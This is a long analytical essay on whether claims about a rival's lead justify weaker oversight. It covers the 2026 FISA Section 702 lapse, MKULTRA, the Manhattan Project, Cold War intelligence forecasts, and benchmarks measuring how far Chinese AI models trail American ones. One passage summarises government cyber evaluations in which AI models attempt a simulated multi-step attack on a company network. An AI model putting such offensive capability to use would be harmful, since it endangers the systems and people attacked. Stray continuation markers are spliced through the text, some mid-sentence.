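Four days before the new deadline, the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) collected further warnings. President Trump credited the law with helping the military in Venezuela and Iran. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that losing or reducing these powers would "degrade our worldwide combat lethality". According to the government, Section 702 supplies information for over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (Michigan Public, 2026). That figure suggests the programme is very useful, but some of the same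 information might be available by other means.

The House failed to pass an extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day. DiMolfetta (2026), in *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday*, attributes the deadlock to disputes over privacy and the future of the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead that office temporarily. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support for renewal then temporarily collapsed.

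These warnings make a threat argument, not a competition argument. Officials wanted to protect soldiers and prevent attacks. Venezuela and Iran are foreign adversaries, but nobody suggested that the United States needed Section 702 because either country was ahead in technology or had weaker surveillance laws.

Officials did not mention AI in these warnings either. Agencies may well use it to translate and sort the messages they collect, but officials did not cite this as a reason for renewing the law.

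### Why the lapse has not yet tested the warnings

Surveillance continued after the law lapsed. According to the Brennan Center, the court had approved a new certification on 17 March 2026 that allows collection until March 2027. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a Congressional Research Service note written ten days after the lapse, explains the legal basis. Under the transition rules, an existing order or directive remains valid until its own expiry date. The court continues to supervise the programme, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits.

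A company might still refuse to cooperate, but a similar case in 2008 suggests that it would lose. The Protect America Act had expired and Yahoo refused to follow a directive issued under it, but the court ruled that the directive was still valid. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (June 2026) made the same point in response to claims that surveillance would "go dark".

Flood's warning about the next morning was wrong because the court had already approved another year of collection. The Joint Chiefs warned about losing the powers, which has not happened. A quiet few months since June do not show that their fears were exaggerated, and an attack would not show that the lapse had caused it.

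A real test could begin on 17 March 2027 if Congress has not acted by then. The government would generally have to seek a court order for each target. The attorney general must approve each application, an official must swear to the facts that make the target a foreign power or its agent, and the court must then find probable cause. If the agencies sought orders for only one in a hundred of their 2025 targets, they would need about 3,500. They might also have to drop targets who have useful information but do not work for a foreign power. A limited exception allows surveillance without a court order for some communications used only by foreign powers.

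The claim that individual orders would slow the agencies down is therefore more plausible for the programme as a whole than it was for the 2007 kidnapping. But it is not a strong argument against requiring warrants to search Americans' messages, because that requirement would leave the collection of foreigners' messages in place. The FBI's 7,413 searches in 2025 come to about 20 a day. Warrants would slow some of those searches, and officials could reasonably ask for an emergency exception, as FISA already has for surveillance.

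Even after March 2027, it would be hard to tell what the country had lost. Officials could make the test fairer by recording in advance which intelligence they expect to lose. Two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked for something similar on 6 June, when they urged the administration to identify the targets at risk and other ways of collecting the same intelligence. They also suggested that it draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, which could soften the effects of the lapse and make the test harder to interpret.

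### The defence bill

In November, the heads of national intelligence and the CIA joined the attorney general in asking Congress to restore the law. They warned that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

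Some of the urgency came from the midterm elections, in which Democrats had won both chambers. The new Congress was likely to be more sympathetic to a warrant requirement. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports renewal, wanted to finish the renewal before the new Congress began because it would otherwise pass "a very different 702" early in 2027. Sledge reports that Senator Ron Wyden, who has long sought stronger privacy protections, opposed a renewal without major reforms.

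Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing the use of the defence bill to renew Section 702. As of 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal. An account published on 4 December reported no later decision, so the bill had apparently not yet restored Section 702.

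## Past claims about a rival's lead, checked against what was later found

Nobody outside government can yet check much of what officials now say about rivals' military technology. Older claims are easier to judge because archives have opened, defectors have talked and analysts have counted missiles in satellite pictures. Two of these older claims, one about communist mind control in the 1950s and the other about a German atomic bomb in the Second World War, helped American programmes escape ordinary controls.

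### MKULTRA and communist mind control

In the early 1950s, many American officials feared that communist states had learned to control minds. Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary and some American prisoners in Korea had made plainly false confessions that were hard to explain. The Church Committee, a 1975–76 Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses, described how American agencies reacted. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) reprints that account.

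The Navy began testing "truth drugs" in 1947 after reports that the Soviets had achieved "amazing results" with them. In 1952 the head of the CIA's medical staff wrote that there was "ample evidence" from interrogations that communists used drugs and electric shock, and complained of America's "apparent laxity". The agency also received reports that the Soviet Union had tried to buy the world's supply of LSD. One CIA officer later testified that "we were literally terrified."

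Richard Helms, then a senior official in the CIA's clandestine branch, proposed MKULTRA in April 1953 as a programme of research on chemical and biological means of altering behaviour. He expected it to have offensive uses, but also to help the country defend itself against "a foe who might not be as restrained" in using such techniques. The programme's founding document therefore contains a constraint claim.

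#### The terms of the waiver

Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, approved the proposal within days. Ten years later the agency's inspector general summarised what Dulles had agreed to in the CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963): "Normal procedures for project approval, funding, and accounting were waived." In practice this meant that:

- the Technical Services Division, which ran the research, had exclusive control of the programme's administration, records and accounts;
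- the division could draw money by signing a simple statement of certification;
- auditors had no access at first, although the agency allowed a limited audit before the end of the first year;
- the division could spend a share of its research budget without formal contracts. Helms proposed 6%, and the programme's share eventually settled at 20%.

Fear of the Soviet Union explains why the programme existed, but only partly explains the waiver. Helms wanted to avoid contracts because they would reveal the government's interest and because researchers feared for their reputations. In 1963 the inspector general wrote that the work was sensitive because many doctors considered it unethical, some of it might be illegal, the final tests endangered the rights of American citizens, and disclosure could provoke a reaction from the American public and foreign intelligence services. Of all these reasons,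 only the concern about foreign intelligence services involves a rival. The others mostly amount to a wish to hide conduct that outsiders would have stopped.

#### What happened without the controls

In November 1953, CIA scientists put LSD in colleagues' after-dinner drinks without telling them. One of those colleagues, an Army scientist named Frank Olson, fell to his death from a New York hotel window just over a week later. From 1955, Bureau of Narcotics officers gave drugs to unsuspecting people for the CIA with no doctor present, sometimes picking them at random in a bar. Some victims were ill for days, and at least one went to hospital.

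The inspector general examined the division in 1957 and missed these tests. A member of his staff learned of them in 1963. The inspectors could not use their routine methods because only two people fully understood the programme and most of what they knew was unwritten. The head of the CIA's audit branch wrote that the arrangement had produced "gross administrative failures" and had often let staff avoid controls on research that was not especially sensitive. The Church Committee found no evidence that anyone had told Congress.

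The inspector general still believed the capability claim, writing in the 1963 report that there was "considerable evidence" that opposing services were "active and highly proficient in this field". But he recommended tighter controls and an end to the covert tests in the United States. He also noted that the division had already contracted some of the research through the agency's ordinary procedures, and that the agency had since developed other secure ways to pay for sensitive work. Because a lighter form of secrecy was available, the argument for the waiver failed on the fourth premise even if one accepted the first.

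Helms, who now ran the clandestine branch, wanted the tests to resume. In late 1964 he warned the director of "apparent Soviet aggressiveness" with covertly administered chemicals and argued that, without realistic testing, the CIA was "less capable of staying up with Soviet advances". According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the director neither approved nor formally refused. The tests did not resume, and in 1973 Helms, by then director himself, had the programme's files destroyed.

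#### How communist interrogators got confessions

The CIA had a good answer to its original question within three years. Hinkle and Wolff (1956), in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"*, drew on experts in communist police methods and on medical and psychological examinations of recently released prisoners. They concluded that the interrogators had refined old police practices, many of which the tsar's secret police had used before 1917. Guards isolated prisoners and kept them cold, hungry and short of sleep. After weeks of this, prisoners depended on the interrogator for company and became unusually open to suggestion.

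Hinkle and Wolff saw no need to assume "occult methods". The results were also less impressive than the word "brainwashing" implied. Interrogators in North Korea pressed one group of captured officers to confess to things they had not done, and 38 confessed while 40 did not. Most people who adopted communist beliefs in prison dropped them within weeks of leaving. American investigators reviewed the recurring reports of confession drugs and found no substantial evidence that a drug had played an important part in any known case.

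The CIA itself had commissioned the study that reached these conclusions, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*, and Wolff and Hinkle delivered it in April 1956. The agency's files also contain *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint*, a CIA paper that attributes the confessions to "ordinary psychological principles". John Gittinger, a former CIA psychologist, told senators in 1977 that by about 1962 he was satisfied that brainwashing with drugs did not exist. He complained that the film *The Manchurian Candidate* had "made something impossible look plausible".

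In 1953 the claim about mind control was arguably a fair estimate that proved wrong. The confessions were real and there were many reports of drugs, although the medical chief was already overstating the case when he claimed "ample evidence". The claim is harder to defend after April 1956, when the CIA received a study that removed much of the original justification for its covert drug tests. The tests continued for seven more years. However, the study was about confessions, so it could not rule out Soviet research on drugs for other purposes. Helms called the signs he saw in 1964 "inexplicable and disturbing", which suggests that he did not know what the Soviets were doing.

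### The Manhattan Project and the German bomb

The fear behind the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, was much better founded. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany began a uranium programme in April 1939, months before President Roosevelt read Albert Einstein's letter warning about such weapons. By 1940 the German army had captured a large supply of uranium in Belgium and the world's largest heavy-water plant in Norway. The two countries' research was at a similar stage until about 1941, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*.

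Then the Germans fell behind. In January 1941 one of their physicists made an error that led them to rule out graphite for reactors, and by the end of 1942 they had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. The Allies knew almost nothing about this. They did know that Germany had uranium, was interested in heavy water and employed Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world.

#### What Congress knew

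The project's leaders kept its purpose from nearly everyone, including most of Congress. Aftergood (2014), a specialist in government secrecy, writes that the project set the pattern for later secret programmes, with hidden budgets, cover stories and minimal notice to Congress. A few legislators knew something about it. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described the arrangement in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). By February 1945, he was struggling to get money for the project without explaining it.

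The secretary of war had spoken to the Speaker of the House and other leaders about a year earlier. Patterson and General George Marshall had testified to a House subcommittee in closed, off-the-record sessions. Most of the money came from general Army accounts, such as one for "Expediting Production". When a second subcommittee asked about the project that February, Patterson's side disclosed that it had spent $1.2 billion but declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

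Other members were less patient. The project employed about 120,000 people, and constituents were writing to Congress about rumours of waste. The War Department had refused to let the Truman Committee, which investigated military spending, visit the plant in Washington State. Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the military appropriations subcommittee, threatened to demand an investigation unless he was told more.

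Patterson suggested giving Engel a rough breakdown of costs for land, housing and roads. He also proposed that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives of "outstanding discretion" to tour the two main plants. Engel and four other House members visited the Tennessee site that May, and the secret held until August. Officials found a form of legislative review they could accept even for the most secret project of the war, but only after most of the money had been spent.

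#### What the Alsos mission found

In 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe to look for Germany's atomic bomb programme. In Strasbourg that November, it found papers showing that the German work was still at the research stage. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that the Germans had not built a bomb and would not build one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The last doubts ended in April 1945, when the team captured most of Germany's uranium. When Germany surrendered in May, its scientists were still trying to start a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had achieved in December 1942.

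The fear of a German bomb was reasonable but proved wrong. Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence notes that officials believed Germany was significantly ahead until their own investigators corrected them. The investigators did so during the war, eight months before the first American bomb test.

The correction made no visible difference to secrecy at home. In a memorandum written three months after the discovery at Strasbourg, Patterson called the project vital to winning the war and did not mention Germany. By then the United States wanted the bomb for use against Japan, and its officials were already thinking about the next rival. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* describes how, shortly after the fighting ended, the Alsos team removed a store of radium from a German town that Soviet troops were due to take over hours later.

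Secrecy probably did help against Germany, because American physicists had agreed not to publish their reactor results and the Germans could not discover their mistake about graphite by reading journals. This supports keeping research papers from the enemy, but it does not show that Engel's cost figures would have helped Heisenberg. The most damaging leaks came from scientists inside the project, such as Klaus Fuchs, who passed designs to the Soviet Union while the War Department turned away a congressional committee.

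### The bomber gap, the missile gap, Team B and laser weapons

Most of the famous mistakes about Soviet strength led to larger military budgets and new weapons, not to exemptions from oversight. They are still useful for judging capability claims because the forecasts contained numbers that people could later compare with what the Soviet Union had.

| Claim | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
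| Bomber gap | In 1956, about 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers by around 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Missile gap | In 1958, about 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962 | A handful in September 1961, fewer than 100 at the end of 1962 |
| Team B | In 1976, perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | About 235 |
| Laser weapons | In the mid-1980s, a possible prototype anti-satellite laser in orbit by about 1990 | None; a mock-up failed to reach orbit in 1987 |

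The bomber estimate rested on little evidence. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same few aircraft past foreign observers more than once. Analysts then calculated how many bombers a Soviet factory could build at full capacity and assumed it would build that many. This was a poor way to predict how many the Soviet government would choose to buy, but analysts had little else to go on until American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. They reduced the forecast over the next few years. In the meantime, Congress added more than $900 million to the Air Force's budget.

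The missile estimate began similarly. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite in 1957, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing missiles. The internal estimates were far too high but came down as evidence arrived. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the official estimate was 10 to 25 launchers.

Public claims were less accurate than the government's estimates. In August 1958 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that the Soviets would have 1,500 missiles by 1962 and 2,000 by 1963. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, when the government's own forecasts were already falling. By then, a claim based on the high end of an old estimate was inflated, even if the estimate had been fair when analysts wrote it. Anyone who has heard only the public version of a capability claim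 therefore needs to know the date of the estimate behind it and which end of the range the speaker chose.

#### Team B

In 1976 the CIA, then under George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts examine the same secret evidence as its own analysts. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, argued that the agency had underestimated Soviet ambitions. Its starting point was reasonable, because official forecasts had been too low for much of the previous decade.

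The Backfire forecast was about twice the actual figure, but even a careful forecast of aircraft production eight years ahead can be off by that much. The panel's treatment of submarine detection is harder to excuse. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a working way to track submarines other than by sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. That reasoning treats a lack of evidence as no less alarming than evidence, so no finding could have counted against the claim.

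The panel wrote for a classified readership, but its conclusions reached the newspapers within weeks. Readers then had the conclusions without the evidence.

#### Laser weapons

In *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated booklet it issued through most of the 1980s, the Pentagon warned about Soviet lasers at the Sary Shagan test site in Kazakhstan and about future weapons in orbit. American scientists and members of Congress visited Sary Shagan in July 1989 and saw equipment far too weak to be the weapon the booklet had suggested.

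The warnings had some basis. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on laser research, and in May 1987 it tried to launch a mock-up of an orbital laser station. The Pentagon had also written in its booklet that the Soviets "could" have a prototype by a certain date, a claim that later findings cannot strictly refute. But readers would have taken the booklet to mean that a usable weapon was close, and that was an exaggeration.

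### When rivals were further ahead than expected

#### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 (National Security Archive, *JOE-1*, 2009). *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* had given mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. American analysts admitted they could not determine the project's exact status. They had also learned that Soviet leaders were seriously disturbed by its lack of progress in the summer of 1947, which must have made a late date seem more likely.

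The historian William Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, calls the CIA's 1948 and 1949 estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb "significantly off-base". The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only a few months, but he was measuring from the earliest date the CIA had thought possible. The date it had thought most probable was wrong by almost four years. Because the choice of date changes how accurate a forecast looks, it matters to decide in advance which one counts.

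The estimate was probably fair on the evidence analysts had. They did not know how much Soviet spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. But the United States was surprised again in August 1953 by the first Soviet thermonuclear test, which came only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

The United States failed to predict the Soviet bomb, but it detected the test soon enough to limit how long the mistake lasted. An Air Force network that collected radioactive particles from the atmosphere was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. This allowed President Truman to announce the test on 23 September, less than four weeks after it happened.

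#### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme and hid much of it in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

American intelligence suspected violations, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviets blamed bad meat, and some prominent Western scientists found that explanation credible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

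This is the strongest historical case for the constraint claim. The rival signed the same rule as the United States and broke it on a huge scale for nearly two decades. Analysts struggled to detect the violation because laboratories, unlike missile silos, are small, and many have legitimate uses.

The government greatly underestimated one Soviet programme but was too alarmed about another alleged one in the same field. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons for use in Southeast Asia, where refugees had described a "yellow rain". Scientists who examined samples of the yellow spots found that they were largely pollen from bee droppings.

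#### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

After the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers became too low. In 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said publicly that the Soviets had given up trying to match the number of American missiles. The Soviets passed the American total of 1,054 intercontinental missiles around the end of the decade and had about 1,500 by 1972.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter reviewed these forecasts in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, taken from the defense secretaries' annual statements to Congress between 1962 and 1971, with the numbers the Soviet Union later deployed. Each prediction gave a high and a low figure. The real number was above the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases and above the high figure in 42.

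Wohlstetter's review disproves the idea that the Pentagon always exaggerates, but it has limits. The 51 predictions repeatedly cover the same few weapons, so misjudging one building programme could produce a dozen errors. Wohlstetter started in 1962, which left out the missile gap. He also counted launchers rather than assessing quality, and some American forecasts of the quality of Soviet weapons in those years, such as missile defences, were too high. Even if his arithmetic is right, it does not establish that underestimates are the general rule.

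#### China's warheads

In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 operational nuclear warheads and would at least double that number within a decade. A year later it expected China to have at least 1,000 by 2030. In 2023 it reported that China had passed 500, so the doubling forecast in 2020 had taken about three years.

The Pentagon's 2020 forecast may have missed by less than it seems. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that tracks nuclear weapons from public information, put China's nuclear stockpile above 300 that year, partly because it counted differently. If its estimate was closer to the truth, the Pentagon had started from too low a number. In 2021, independent researchers also found large fields of new Chinese missile silos in commercial satellite pictures. The forecast was probably reasonable until that discovery made it out of date.

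All the later figures are also estimates, since nobody outside China has counted the warheads. In December 2025 the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s and said growth had slowed, but it still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. That forecast can't be checked until then.

### How often intelligence forecasts are wrong

These cases can't show how often forecasts about a rival are wrong, because historians chose them for being wrong. If analysts made 1,000 such forecasts, a book about the ten most important failures would look the same whether 50 or 500 had failed badly. Correct forecasts are also easily forgotten. Many people know the estimate from 1958, but hardly anybody remembers the one from September 1961, which was close to the truth.

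The famous cases also give a skewed picture of whether governments more often overestimate or underestimate their rivals. An underestimate is exposed suddenly, for example by a nuclear test, while an overestimate may come to light only when archives open or an expected war does not happen. The rival may also have encouraged the overestimate. Some forecasts change what happens because governments act on them, and this can make the forecasts wrong. If the United States had built fewer missiles in the early 1960s, the Soviets might have built fewer later.

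Official estimates of a rival's strength have erred in both directions. Estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles were too high in the late 1950s and too low in the 1960s. *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces* (1989), an internal CIA study, reviewed the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that they had consistently overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its weapons. The study is better evidence than a list of scandals because it covers the whole run of estimates. Correcting every official forecast downwards would have improved accuracy in some periods and produced serious errors in others.

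The most thorough study of intelligence forecasts, David Mandel and Alan Barnes's *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), is more encouraging. It compared 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit's reports with what happened. Analysts had given each forecast a probability, so the researchers could measure both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Good calibration means that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

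The Canadian analysts did very well on both. Their most common fault was calling an event likely when they had good reason to call it almost certain. They were more underconfident about difficult questions and about those that mattered most for policy.

That result is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence agencies habitually exaggerate, but it doesn't transfer easily to a military technology race. Most of the Canadian forecasts were about near-term political and security events, such as whether a government would fall or a peace agreement would hold, and analysts get frequent feedback on such questions. An estimate of how many bombers a rival will have in eight years can be checked only once, usually after the analysts who made it have changed jobs. The unit also wrote for officials inside government, and Mandel and Barnes did not test what ministers said in public afterwards.

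No comparable study seems to exist of the claims officials have used to justify less oversight. To conduct one, researchers would have to collect every such claim over some period, including forgotten ones, separate internal estimates from public statements, and score each against a date and a number fixed in advance. Many claims would be impossible to score because a phrase like "ahead in AI" includes neither a date nor a number.

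Without such a study, the historical record provides no fixed discount for new claims, including claims about Chinese AI, but it is more useful for identifying what makes a claim likely to fail. The bomber forecast was wrong because analysts assumed the government would buy as many bombers as its factories could build, and the missile forecast because they had almost no pictures of the launch sites. Both forecasts improved quickly once analysts could see what had been built. Soviet biological weapons stayed hidden longer because so little was visible from above, and software on a classified military network is at least as well hidden as a laboratory.

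## Chinese AI today: what is measured, and what rules China follows

Anyone can test the AI models that Chinese companies sell or give away, so claims about China's commercial AI are much easier to check than Cold War estimates of Soviet bombers were. Outsiders know far less about how the Chinese military uses AI or which rules it follows. The competition argument is about military and intelligence AI, so evidence about commercial AI can settle only part of it.

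### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, according to the most careful measurements from 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to December 2025, an American model always had the highest score. The best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

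The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. The nine benchmarks covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. From the record of which models solved which tasks, it estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, assuming that

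*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same week, scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's.

Two months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it comparable overall to an American model from December 2025, about six months older, and comparable in cybersecurity to one from February 2026, a little over four months older.

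Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a much smaller gap between the two countries' top models, one that "has closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) quotes the index's finding that American and Chinese models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", and reports that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March 2026.

The Stanford figure probably comes from Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. The previous year's edition used Arena's ratings for this comparison. If so, the percentage means little by itself. The top ratings were around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and users preferred the leading model's answer about 56% of the time. Two models can be that close in ordinary conversation while one is much better at hard tasks.

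Other percentage figures for the US-China gap also can't be converted into months unless we know how quickly scores on the same tests rise, though their trend is informative. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% gap in June 2026, compared with 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

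### Working out a lag in months

To find the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and looks for the last day on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Epoch AI has published scores that allow the calculation for Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that caused alarm in Washington in July 2026:

1. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it scored 157.33.
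2. The leading American model from 5 February was GPT-5.3 Codex, with 156.22, so Kimi K3 had caught up with it.
3. GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead on 5 March with 158.55. That is 1.22 points above Kimi K3, so it counts as better.
4. From 5 March to 16 July is 133 days, or about 4.4 months.

A rougher calculation gives the same result. On 16 July, the top American model, Claude Fable 5, was 5.15 points ahead of Kimi K3. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so that lead equals about 4.4 months of progress.

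The agreement makes the result look more precise than it is. If Kimi K3 had scored 0.22 points higher, it would have counted as equal to GPT-5.4 Pro, and the lag would have been 84 days, or 2.8 months. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores stay fixed, the ends of that interval give lags of 5.3 and 2.8 months.

The lag also depends on the date, because it shrinks when a Chinese company releases a better model and then grows until the next such release. On 15 July the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was 216 days behind, or about seven months. The next day the lag was just over four months. Commentators who write in the week of a big Chinese release therefore see the gap at its smallest. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a possible lag of up to nine months.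 It attributes this partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

The definition of catching up can also add months to the measured lag. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight. Edwards and Emberson counted an open model as level if it plausibly matched the closed one given the uncertainty in the scores. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew from four months to six. They also warned that companies sometimes hold back their strongest closed models, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

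### Choosing the benchmark

DeepSeek V4 is the clearest example of how much the choice of tests matters. It was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks. Epoch's scores and one-point rule put it about six and a half months behind.

The individual results explain most of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. A test can hardly separate good models when they all score 90% or more. The gap was much wider on a test of abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 got 46% and GPT-5.5 got 79%, and on CAISI's unpublished software test, where they got 44% and 78%. An unpublished test is fairer because developers cannot have trained a model on its questions, even by accident.

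CAISI may not be neutral. It says that President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and that its role includes advancing American leadership in AI. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a setup error less likely.

Kimi K3 could be ahead of, level with or far behind the best American models, depending on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline partly on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), in which Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's newest model on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's on 12.

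British and American government testers got a very different result in cybersecurity, which is closer to intelligence work than web design is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In a second test, with 41 software flaws, the best American models used about 20 to take full control, and Kimi K3 used none. The testers called these results preliminary and did not estimate the gap in months. Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a model that is well behind can still be dangerous.

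Estimates of the overall gap between American and Chinese AI varied widely after Kimi K3's release. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The newsletter Interconnects suggested a gap of three to five months. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi guessed six months and thought the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practice.

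In 2026, China was close behind in general-purpose models and ahead only on particular tests. If the gap in military AI is similar, a lead of four to eight months is short enough for a long delay to matter.

### Dated forecasts about Chinese AI

Several prominent Americans have made forecasts about Chinese AI that are specific enough to score, at least in part.

| Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
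| Eric Schmidt, November 2017: China will catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate AI industries by 2030 | Wrong for 2020 and 2025 on general-purpose models; 2030 not yet due |
| National Security Commission on AI, March 2021: China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends do not change | Not yet due |
| Nicolas Chaillan, October 2021: the contest is already over, and America has no chance in 15 to 20 years | First part wrong for commercial AI; second part due between 2036 and 2041 |
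| Eric Schmidt, May 2024: America is two or three years ahead | Too long; about 14 months on Epoch's index |

Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was too pessimistic about America in 2017 and too optimistic in 2024. Chinese companies were already among the best in NIST's facial recognition tests by 2018. That matters for surveillance, but it only partly supports his 2017 forecast, which was about AI in general.

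Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise it. The commission wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world leader in AI. This forecast was cautious and depended on trends continuing. One of the most important trends changed in October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, so it may never be possible to judge the forecast's accuracy properly.

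Chaillan, the former Pentagon software chief whose claim the Atlantic Council disputed, made almost the whole competition argument. He told the Financial Times that Chinese companies were investing heavily in AI without regard to ethics, while American debates about AI ethics were slowing the Pentagon down. His "already over" claim was exaggerated even then if he meant commercial AI, since American companies led in both language models and the chips needed to train them. He may have meant military AI, which is harder to judge, but he offered no public measurement of that either.

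### What is known about Chinese military AI

Since researchers cannot test the classified software of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), they study what it buys and what its scholars write.

In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk and two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined about 66,000 public purchasing records from 2020. They found 343 AI contracts, in areas such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and equipment maintenance, and used them to estimate that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later CSET study of 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 found that most of the organisations that won more than once were not traditional state-owned arms suppliers. The PLA can evidently buy from China's commercial AI industry, so a narrower commercial gap may help it.

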